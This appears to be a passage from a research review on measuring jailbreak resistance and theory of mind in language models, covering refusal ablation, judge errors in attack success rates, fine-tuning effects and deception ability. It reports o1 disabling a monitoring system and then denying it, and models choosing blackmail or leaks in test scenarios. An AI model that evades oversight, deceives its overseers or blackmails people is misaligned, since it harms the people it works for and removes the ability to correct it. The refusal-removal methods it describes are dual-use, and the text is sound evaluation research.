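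The researchers collected these requests from public test sets to use as probes. They are not the data Meta used to train Llama or Google used to train Gemma, so they can't show what those models learned from. They do show that an intervention based almost entirely on requests about misuse also changes a model's answers about minds. The two behaviours are therefore connected in the finished model, but that connection could have formed in more than one way.

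Šekrst's work on Olmo 2 makes a different explanation likely for at least part of the effect. Someone put denials of consciousness into that model's instruction data, so it learned them along with everything else an assistant should say. If Llama and Gemma were trained on similar examples, denying consciousness and refusing harmful requests might share much of the same internal machinery, because in both the assistant politely declines to go along with the user. Switching off one would then weaken the other. This would explain how the models rate themselves and chatbots. It less clearly explains their ratings of oceans and cheetahs, unless the models generalised from denials about AI to anything that isn't human.

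### A safety-removed model is not a base model

Kim and colleagues describe switching off refusal as a way to "simulate behaviour in the absence of safety fine-tuning". This is the weakest step in the argument, because the intervention doesn't change the model's weights and leaves any other effects of safety training in place.

The researchers' design can detect only damage that disappears when refusal is switched off. Suppose safety training lowered a model's score on belief questions from 70% to 62% by making small changes throughout its weights. Switching off refusal would make the model answer harmful requests again, but its score could easily stay at 62%. The researchers would see no change and conclude that safety training had left theory of mind intact.

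A base model would be a more natural point of comparison, but neither study gave one the survey or the theory-of-mind tests. Kim and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 8B and used it for the internal comparison. They say they lacked access to the base versions of Gemma 2. However, Trott and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma 2 2B, so other researchers had access to at least one of the two.

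Base models would be more useful for the theory-of-mind tests than for the survey. When a base model completes a sentence about its own consciousness, it may be continuing the text as a human author would. Šekrst argues that such statements aren't about the machine. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) adds that nobody knows how often current systems would claim to be conscious if developers hadn't trained them not to. A question about where David will look for the wine doesn't have this problem, because it isn't about the model. The studies that have compared base and instruction-tuned models on such questions found no general loss of accuracy, but they measured the combined effect of all the instruction training, so gains from the rest of the training could hide a small loss from safety training.

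To separate these effects, researchers would have to train models for the purpose. With Olmo 2, for example, they could make four instruction-tuned copies of the same base model. They would train one on all the data, one on data without refusals of harmful requests, one on data without denials of consciousness, and one on data without either. If the copies trained on denials did worse on belief questions but not on matched control questions, the original worry would be right. If only the copies trained on refusals did worse, the cause would be ordinary safety training. With only the 70 mental-state statements in MoToMQA, the results would probably be inconclusive. Ruling out a loss of 5 points would take several hundred independent questions, and probably closer to a thousand.

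## How reliable is a jailbreak-resistance score after a model has been modified?

Kim and colleagues checked that they had switched off refusal by giving the altered models a set of harmful requests and counting how many the models answered. For Llama 3 8B, one method of counting gave 100% and another gave 82%.

An attack success rate depends on four things: a set of harmful requests, a way of presenting them, a judge that labels each reply, and a rule for turning the labels into a percentage. Modifying the model can affect how well these work, so the rate can change even if the model is as willing to help with harmful requests as it was before.

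### What goes into the score

SORRY-Bench, a widely used test set, has 440 requests, ten on each of 44 topics ranging from terrorism to unqualified legal advice. All requests count equally, so a model that starts giving legal advice could get the same score as one that starts helping terrorists. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study, whose highest attack success rate was for political requests that were arguably not harmful.

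Researchers can present the requests plainly or rephrase them to get past refusals. Only the second method measures jailbreak resistance in the strict sense. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used both methods with 264 requests and eight open models in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. On average, 11.08% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% for the rephrased ones. The researchers call this 7.57-point difference the resilience gap.

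The gap can mislead if it is reported alone. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's unsafe replies from 10% to 30% on plain requests and from 40% to 45% on rephrased ones. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, although the model has become less safe on both. Three of the larger models in the study had negative gaps because they gave fewer unsafe replies to rephrased requests than to plain ones. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may not have understood the rephrased request. A modification that makes a model less capable could therefore make it look more resistant.

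The score also depends on how the percentage is calculated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends stating whether it is the share of replies that are harmful or the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply. If each reply independently has a 5% chance of being harmful and each request is tried ten times, the first rate is 5% and the second is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

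### How much depends on the judge

Kim and colleagues used two judges. One searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as a success. The other, LlamaGuard2, is a classifier that labels a reply safe or unsafe according to its content. These were the attack success rates before and after the researchers switched off refusal:

| Model | Refusal phrases: before / after | LlamaGuard2: before / after |
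|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8% / 97% | 2% / 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% / 95% | 2% / 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% / 100% | 3% / 82% |

The intervention worked according to both judges, refusal-phrase matching and the LlamaGuard2 classifier, but their scores after it differ by 12 to 18 points. A reply can avoid every refusal phrase and still be too vague or irrelevant to help anyone, and the classifier may also miss some harmful replies. The choice of judge would matter more for a smaller change, or for ranking the modified models. Llama is the most compliant of the three by refusal phrases, but the three are practically tied by LlamaGuard2.

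More sophisticated judges also make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. In one set of 330 replies without an outright refusal, people had labelled 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. The judge from the JailbreakBench test agreed with the human label 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it called successful really were. Together with Mu's other figures, this implies that it flagged about 85 replies, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its attack success rate would be 26%, only 4 points above the human-labelled rate, because the wrong flags and the misses partly offset each other.

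The most accurate judge, JADES, breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the unsuccessful replies in this set. Each of Mu's two sets of replies came from a team that had also built one of the judges, which might have favoured that team's judge. However, JADES also did best on the set its developers hadn't made.

A simple formula shows when such errors matter for comparing two versions of a model. Let *s* be the true share of harmful replies, *t* the share of these that the judge catches, and *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly flags:

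measured rate = *t* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)

If *t* and *f* stay the same, the measured change is (*t* − *f*) times the true change. For example, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others would turn a true rise of 20 points into a measured rise of 17, which is too small but in the right direction.

The score becomes much less reliable when the modification changes the judge's error rate. Suppose 10% of replies are harmful both before and after fine-tuning, and the judge always catches 90% of them. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies before fine-tuning, the measured rate is 13.5%. If fine-tuning makes the replies so odd that the judge wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones, the measured rate nearly triples to 36%, even though the model is no less safe. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns about this kind of bias when researchers compare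 different systems, and the warning applies equally to two versions of one model.

### When a modified model stops making sense

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found a real case of this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They argue that earlier studies of fine-tuning and safety chose their training settings rather arbitrarily. Developers normally fine-tune a model to make it better at something and keep the version that does best, so the researchers did the same.

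They fine-tuned each of four instruction-tuned models on five harmless datasets. One, Alpaca, consists of general instructions. The other four have answers that a program can check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice science questions (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). They tried four training settings for each combination of model and dataset, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data.

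They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four collections, phrased plainly, and used Llama Guard 3, a later version of Kim and colleagues' classifier, to label the replies. These are the percentages it labelled unsafe, using the fine-tuned version with the highest accuracy on each task:

| Training task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.4% | 5.1% | 27.0% | 6.8% |
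| GSM8K | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Science10k | 10.8% | 3.6% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| ARC | 10.7% | 6.5% | 48.7% | 35.8% |
| BoolQ | 17.1% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

In the ARC results, both Qwen models became more accurate on science questions, with the 4B model rising from 78% to 87% and the 8B model from 86% to 91%, but they also seemed to become far more dangerous.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues read the replies and found that models trained on ARC and BoolQ had often overfitted to the answer format. The right answer to an ARC question is a single letter, and some models responded to harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives hardly any help. It also labelled a reply unsafe when a Llama model trained on BoolQ had written only "FALSE". Vishnubhotla and colleagues think such exchanges were probably too different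 from Llama Guard's training data for its labels to be reliable.

The same problem could make a model look safer. Qwen 3 4B's unsafe rate fell from 27.0% to 5.2% after training on BoolQ. If it was now answering most requests with "True" or "False", the drop is weak evidence of how it would respond to a harmful request in a format that allowed a longer answer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest adapting the safety test to the format of the training task in such cases.

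They also recommend always measuring perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model. For a reply of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*)

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. Vishnubhotla and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Higher perplexity suggests less coherent text, and versions of Qwen 3 4B with higher perplexity tended to have higher unsafe rates. Perplexity can't detect every useless reply, though, because a fluent paragraph about the wrong subject can have low perplexity.

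The scores also depended on the judge. Models trained on Alpaca mostly continued to write normal replies, but the compliance rate from a second judge, trained to classify whether a reply complies with the request, was generally higher than the unsafe rate from Llama Guard. The two rates can differ because a model can comply without writing anything harmful. For Llama 3.2 1B, unsafe replies sometimes became less common as training continued, while compliance became more common.

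The choice of test requests could also reverse the conclusion about whether training had made a model safer. After training on the math problems in GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer unsafe replies than its starting model to requests from SORRY-Bench, but more to 500 requests that the researchers had selected from another collection for their clearly harmful intent.

These problems also affect tests of methods for protecting safety during fine-tuning. One such method, SafeLoRA, reduced Qwen 3 4B's unsafe rate after ARC training from 48.7% to between 4% and 6%. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that SafeLoRA also made replies more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ. Much of the apparent safety gain may therefore come from replies being coherent enough again for the judge to label properly.

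### The same training with a different result

Repeating a training run can change the score even if the judge, the requests and the training data stay the same. A starting number called the seed determines random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model and a Mistral model on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each setup. They used SORRY-Bench and its judge to measure how often the models complied.

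In the most extreme case, the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the same data, depending on the seed. A 9-point range over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. With that much variation, two training methods that are equally safe on average would often differ by 5 points if a researcher ran each once, and occasionally by more than 10. With five runs of each, the 95% margin of error on the difference would still be nearly 6 points.

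Testing the same trained model again also changed the score. One model responded to a hateful request by criticising the user in one run and writing the abuse in another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the Llama models' average scores but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Despite this variation, fine-tuning raised compliance substantially in every setup with the two open models. The content of the training data seems to have mattered more than the process of fine-tuning. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, compliance rose much less. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became safer after fine-tuning on harmless data, but OpenAI checks fine-tuned models against its usage policies and may apply other safeguards, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning itself.

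The language of the training data can matter too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, wrote 1,000 harmless examples in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They used each version to train six small instruction-tuned models, with three seeds each. Counting the starting models and some extra experiments, they tested 357 models on SORRY-Bench. These are the shares of English requests that three of the models complied with:

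| Starting model | Before training | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The score could also depend on the language of the requests. After training on Hindi data, Llama 3.2 1B complied more often with English requests but less often with Hindi ones, where its rate fell from 23.0% to 13.7%. The largest relative increase was in Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many Portuguese requests after training on Portuguese data. Training in languages other than English generally made this model comply less often with English requests, so a test in English would have missed the increase.

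Results for the less common languages are less certain because Hawkins and colleagues translated the replies into English before judging them. Reviewers found only 74% of the Irish and Tagalog translations accurate, compared with over 90% for the other languages. Compliance also depended on the strength of training. After Hindi training, Gemma 3 1B complied with 76.8% of English requests, but with 44.8% when the training used a gentler setting.

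Hawkins and colleagues also gave the models harmless requests. After training, Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer of these as well as fewer harmful ones, so it had probably become worse at answering anything. Gemma 3 1B complied with harmless requests about as often as before, so its increased compliance with harmful requests looks like a real loss of refusal. When the researchers trained the models for five passes, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because the models had stopped working properly. As Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refused every request would be useless despite its perfect safety score.

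### Why base models fit the measure badly

A base model given a harmful request might add details to it, write a second request, or produce an online discussion about the first, instead of answering or refusing. Most judges have no category for such replies.

Different judges would therefore classify the same reply in opposite ways. A search for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack because it contains no apology. SORRY-Bench's judge, which has to choose between "complies" and "doesn't comply", is instructed to choose the second for related but unhelpful text. A base model that never refused anything could thus have an attack success rate close to 100% with one judge and close to zero with the other. Measuring perplexity wouldn't solve this, since the reply may be fluent.

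Giving the base model worked examples would help, but it would also influence the result, because the model will tend to answer if the examples show an assistant answering every request and to refuse if they include refusals. A judge with a third category, for replies that neither help nor refuse, would at least show how often the problem occurs. Until researchers do this, a difference in attack success rate between a base model and its instruction-tuned version is hard to interpret as a difference in safety.

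This could affect the results of Fraser and colleagues. Their paper describes both open models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, the pretrained versions. If they used those, compliance may have been low at first partly because the models didn't respond as assistants, and some of the increase may come from learning to follow instructions. The links may be wrong. But Hawkins and colleagues, who used the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, saw a rise of only 4 points after English training, though with far less data.

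### What researchers should report

A score for a modified model needs at least five things alongside it:

1. **The score before modification**, from the same requests, settings and judges. Without it, nobody can tell what the modification changed.
2. **Results from two judges** that work differently, such as one for harmful content and one for compliance. If they disagree, the researchers should read a sample of the replies.
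3. **A coherence check**, including the share of replies that neither help nor refuse.
4. **The share of harmless requests the model refuses**, to show whether it has become more careful about harm or just less helpful.
5. **Results from several training seeds**, with the range as well as the average. This doesn't apply to switching off refusal while a model runs, which involves no training, but repeated tests are still useful there.

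In an invented example, a developer fine-tunes a model with five seeds and reports these results:

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned models: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: reply labelled unsafe by the first judge | 8% | 30% (21–38%) |
| Harmful requests: reply labelled compliant by the second judge | 10% | 14% (11–17%) |
| Harmful requests: reply neither helps nor refuses | 1% | 24% (15–31%) |
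| Harmless requests: model refuses | 5% | 6% (4–8%) |

After fine-tuning, the first judge's rate of unsafe replies is almost four times as high (first row), but the second judge's rises by only 4 points. About a quarter of the replies now neither help nor refuse. If the first judge labels most of those replies unsafe, they could account for nearly all of the increase in its rate. The developer should check them by hand before concluding that the training weakened the model's refusals.

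## Should theory of mind and jailbreak resistance be assessed together or separately?

The evidence favours assessing theory of mind and jailbreak resistance on the same versions of a model and reporting the scores side by side, but not merging them into one number.

### The trouble with a single number

Suppose model A scores 80 out of 100 on theory of mind and 40 on jailbreak resistance, while model B scores 40 and 80. Both average 60, but A is good at working out what people believe and answers most harmful requests, while B refuses most of those requests but is poor at working out beliefs. A developer who saw only the average wouldn't know whether to improve a model's theory of mind or its jailbreak resistance.

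However the two tests are weighted in a combined score, a large enough gain on one can hide a loss on the other. The scores also aren't on the same scale. Guessing earns 50 on a belief test with two options, so a score of 60 is barely better than chance, whereas a resistance score of 60 means the model withstood 60% of the harmful requests.

Merging makes more sense when two tests measure nearly the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, checked how far this is true of eight safety tests. They used a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability from the particular questions it passes:

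*P*(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. The researchers estimated a separate ability for each test and compared these abilities across 134 models.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so averaging them would lose little information. But both had correlations of about −0.7 with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Averaging either one with that test would largely cancel out what each measures. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness about refusing (correlation 0.01). One underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

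A single score summarizes safety poorly, even without theory of mind included. Across the 56 tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), tests of the same capability tended to rank models similarly, while tests with the same safety label often didn't. A word like "safety" may cover several separate things, so this disagreement doesn't mean the safety tests are bad.

Theory of mind and refusal can also change independently. When Kim and colleagues switched off refusal, theory-of-mind scores changed moderately at most. If the two scores had been averaged, readers would have seen a large drop but couldn't have told which score accounted for most of it.

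### Why the same versions need both tests

A model's refusals can lower its score on an ability test. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, mention one remedy, asking the model which interpretation of the story is more plausible instead of asking for a definite judgment. A researcher who also measures how often the model refuses harmless requests is more likely to notice the problem.

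A model can also score as safe because it is weak. AgentHarm gives a model tools and a harmful task with several steps, then scores how much of the task it completes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. Of the 18 models compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1, although it was among the weakest on a difficult science exam. The score doesn't show whether it refused the tasks or tried and failed. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral Nemo did slightly worse on the exam and scored only 0.35 for safety.

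The opposite mistake happens too, as when a judge labels a single-letter reply unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe this as the judge mistaking a lack of capability for a lack of safety.

One modification can change both theory-of-mind and safety scores. Gong and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised Llama's score on belief stories but lowered its ethics scores in conversation. Measuring only the stories would have made the training look successful. Combining a story score from one paper with a safety score from another wouldn't be a good substitute for measuring both on the same model, because the papers may use different model versions and prompts.

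### Are more capable models harder to jailbreak?

Separate tests would be less necessary if jailbreak resistance followed general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether results on a wide range of safety tests follow general ability. They define "safetywashing" as presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

Their method has three steps:

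1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability tests, such as mathematics and exam questions, and put each test on a common scale.
2. Find the combination of tests along which the models differ most (the first principal component). A model's position along it is its capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. A result of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

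For 26 chat models, the capabilities score explained about 71% of the variation on the capability tests. It also predicted scores on several supposed safety tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions (correlation 0.81), and ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise everyday moral considerations (0.82). Both correlations are higher than the average of 0.68 between two capability tests.

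By contrast, more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. Ren and colleagues scored jailbreak tests so that higher meant safer, and found correlations with capability of −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.43 for jailbreaks written and refined by another language model, and −0.28 for strings of text that a program had optimised to prevent refusal. With only 26 models, though, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.63 to 0.08.

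These models are now old, and later studies have found different relationships. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' general quality, as rated by users, with how rarely they tended towards harmful behaviour when acting as agents. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) compared exam scores with attack success rates for ten models in ten languages. Wang and colleagues compared exam scores with resistance to three published jailbreak templates, for 21 models and then for a larger set of 41. In this table, a positive correlation means that more capable models were safer:

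| Study | Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| *PropensityBench* | Harmful tendencies in agents | about 0.10 |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Attacks in ten languages | 0.47 |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | The same, after removing the average of each model and language | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | Three jailbreak templates, 21 models | 0.08 |
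| Wang and colleagues | The same templates, 41 models | 0.34 |

None of these correlations is strong enough for a capability score to replace a jailbreak test. Some are positive and others negative, which could be due to newer models, different attacks or chance. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar exam scores often differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them, so developers' choices probably affect safety.

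In *XL-SafetyBench*, better exam scores seemed to go with fewer successful attacks, but the relationship disappeared once the researchers removed the average of each model and each language. A model that did unusually well in one language, compared with its own average and with other models in that language, was no safer there. We therefore can't use a correlation across different models to predict how safety will change when one model is modified and its scores improve.

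Small samples can mislead as well. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing or failing harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A link between theory of mind and jailbreak resistance found in a handful of models could be unreliable for the same reason.

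None of these comparisons uses theory of mind as its measure of capability. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave may not. Theory-of-mind questions look more like tests of knowledge, and larger models do somewhat better on the Trott passages, so theory-of-mind scores may well rise with general ability. Ren and colleagues advise measuring such correlations. If the scores do rise with general ability, a developer who presented a better theory-of-mind score as progress in safety would be safetywashing.

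### Is theory of mind itself a risk?

Knowing what someone believes, and how those beliefs could change, makes it easier to mislead them deliberately. For this reason, Aoshima and Akiyama argue that safety evaluations should include theory of mind. They cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o1 model could disable a monitoring system and then deny knowing about it. They hope theory-of-mind tests will help show whether such behaviour comes from something like an intention or only from predicting the next token.

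The tests covered 11 small open-weight models from three series, released between 2023 and 2024. Some questions were about plain facts in a story. Others were behaviour questions from SimpleToM, including some about stories in which a seller or company hides something from a customer. In one story, a herbal tea contains a toxic ingredient that isn't on the label, and the model has to predict whether a character named Lisa will drink it.

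Later Llama models did better than earlier ones on facts and irony but worse on both kinds of false-belief questions. Later Mistral models improved on facts and on both kinds of false-belief questions. No model averaged 0.6 or more on either kind, where guessing would give 0.5.

Aoshima and Akiyama also compared five of the models with their base versions. They scored each answer by

*S* = *p*(right option) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

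where *p*(A) and *p*(B) are the probabilities the model gives to the two options. These are the average scores before and after instruction tuning:

| Model | Facts | False belief | False belief with something hidden by a seller or provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 0.54 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.85 | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.81 | 0.29 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.34 |
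| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.65 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.66 → 0.86 | 0.34 → 0.33 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

The score is the probability a model gives the right option, so it can change when a model becomes more confident, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a base model gives the right option 40% of the probability on every question and the tuned model gives it 25%. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although both models prefer the wrong option every time. Greater confidence could explain much of why tuning seems to have improved reading and damaged the understanding of deceived people. It would push low scores down and high scores up, which matches most of the table but not Llama 2's fall from 0.54 to 0.43 in the last column.

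Aoshima and Akiyama go further than their results allow when they conclude that none of the models had the abilities needed for manipulation or scheming. The questions test whether a model can predict what a deceived customer will do, not whether it can deceive a customer, and they say they found no suitable test of the deceiver's side.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested something closer to this. They gave the model a belief to bring about in a character, instead of asking what the character believes. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room, while it is actually in reception. The model can move people and objects between rooms but can't tell Olivia anything. It has to put her and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then move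 the laptop to reception.

The researchers made 600 tasks of this kind, with up to three goals combined, and 440 of them involved a false belief. For each task they also wrote an ordinary version, with a finished story and questions about it. A model passed the ordinary version only if it answered every question correctly. These are the results for the false-belief tasks:

| | Answering questions about the story | Bringing the belief about |
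|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |
| People | Not tested | 54.8% |

Gemini was the best of these models at answering questions and the worst at creating beliefs. GPT-5 was the only model that clearly beat the human participants. Even for GPT-5, performance on an ordinary question poorly predicted performance on the matching task, since it succeeded at 74 of the 102 tasks where it had failed the ordinary version. A model's score on stories like the one about David and the wine is therefore weak evidence of whether it could give David a false belief.

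The comparison with people is rough. Forty people took part online, and they had to pass two practice tasks first. They used a drag-and-drop display, while the models used text commands. The characters also always went where the model sent them, which makes them much easier to deceive than real people.

All the models and the human participants did better when the goal was to create a true belief than a false one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. The result may only mean that true beliefs are easier to create, because nobody has to miss anything. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model, which makes the finding less reassuring.

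The same ability has honest uses. An assistant could notice that a user doesn't know a friend's plane is late and show the user the latest flight data. A tutor needs to know what a student has misunderstood. Winnie Street, who worked on the study with Slater, had already written about both the benefits and the risks in a 2024 paper subtitled *Opportunities and Risks*. There is little evidence so far that higher test scores bring these benefits, and Gong and colleagues' user study found no visible gain from training on belief stories.

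The evidence about harm is incomplete too. Slater and colleagues measured whether models could create false beliefs when told to, but say their results don't show when a model would choose to. A model with a low theory-of-mind score isn't necessarily safe either, since models may persuade people through rhetoric without tracking what those people believe.

This uncertainty is another reason not to merge the scores. Anyone who adds theory of mind to a safety score has to decide whether more of it raises or lowers the total. It should probably raise the total for a tutor, but the answer is much less clear for an agent that negotiates with strangers on someone's behalf.

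### What jailbreak resistance leaves out

A good jailbreak score doesn't show whether a model will manipulate people. The victim of manipulation may be the user, and there may be no harmful request to refuse. A model could decline every request in SORRY-Bench and still mislead a customer about a refund. The instruction to give Olivia a false belief about a laptop also doesn't look like something a safety-trained model should refuse.

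Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that a model can be prone to one of these kinds of harm without being prone to the other. They tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios where nobody had asked them to. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. After adjusting for exam scores, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, but only at 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

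AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is unsurprising. With 19 models from eight organisations, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. Blackmail is also a threat, which is different from planting a false belief. Still, the results don't support using a jailbreak score as a general measure of how a model will treat people.

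A direct test would give a model an ordinary goal that it could reach faster by misleading someone, then record whether it misled them. Slater and colleagues suggest adding motives to their tasks, which would be a step toward this. A report would need both kinds of test, because their current tasks measure an ability rather than the model's tendency to mislead.

### Testing before and after safeguards

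In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI proposes a way to report both what a model can do and what it will do. Companies should first test dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, to show how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. They should then measure how well the safeguards work by testing whether the protected model still refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks its safeguards.

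FAR.AI illustrated this with four models that are now old. It couldn't get versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then turned those questions into the kind of request someone might make while building a chemical weapon:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
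| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The chemistry scores alone don't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which complied far more often, nor do the compliance rates alone distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 could do more harm if someone removed its safeguards. FAR.AI set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and only GPT-4o raised a serious concern by those standards. FAR.AI describes both thresholds as arbitrary and the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety evaluation.

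Testing theory of mind in a safety-removed model can show how well the model reasons about beliefs when refusals don't interfere, but not how well it reasoned before safety training. Anthropic similarly measured dangerous capabilities in "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5.

The details of FAR.AI's approach carry over less well. Its two tests cover the same chemistry, so the knowledge measured by one would make compliance on the other dangerous. Belief stories and ordinary jailbreak tests lack this connection, because knowing that David will look in the garage doesn't help with a cyberattack. A better-matched pair would measure ability with tasks like Slater and colleagues' and test compliance using requests to deceive a particular person for a harmful purpose.

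A threshold for "too much" theory of mind would also be hard to justify. Most users lose nothing if a chatbot knows little about chemical weapons, but it could stop being a useful assistant if developers suppressed its ability to work out what people know. Safeguards should therefore target deception without weakening that ability, and testing the model before and after they are added would show whether they do.

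### A table for four versions of one model

A joint report can be short. In this invented example, a developer has a base model, an instruction-tuned version, a version of the tuned model with further training on belief stories, and a safety-removed version of the tuned model. All four complete the same 1,000 unfinished belief passages, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, and the same control passages. They also receive the same requests:

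| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Trained on belief stories | Safety-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief items correct | 58% | 70% | 82% | 71% |
| Control items correct | 74% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Harmful requests: model complies | 12% | 6% | 3% | 85% |
| Harmless requests: model refuses | 1% | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful requests: reply neither helps nor refuses | 85% | 1% | 36% | 3% |

The last row, which checks coherence, shows that most of the base model's replies were neither answers nor refusals, so its 12% compliance isn't comparable with the other figures.

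The safety-removed model differs from the instruction-tuned version mainly in compliance, which rises from 6% to 85%. Its belief score rises by one point, its control score stays the same and its replies still make sense. If the passages are independent and 10% of the belief answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the one-point change is about 1 point. The 90% interval then runs from −0.6 to 2.6, well inside a 5-point margin. The developer can say that switching off refusal made no important difference to scores on this test of theory of mind.

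The version trained on belief stories seems to be better than the instruction-tuned model at both theory of mind and jailbreak resistance. Its belief score is 12 points higher, its control score is only 1 point higher, and it complies with half as many harmful requests. Averaging each model's belief score with the share of harmful requests it didn't answer would give this version 89.5, compared with 82 for the instruction-tuned model and 43 for the safety-removed one.

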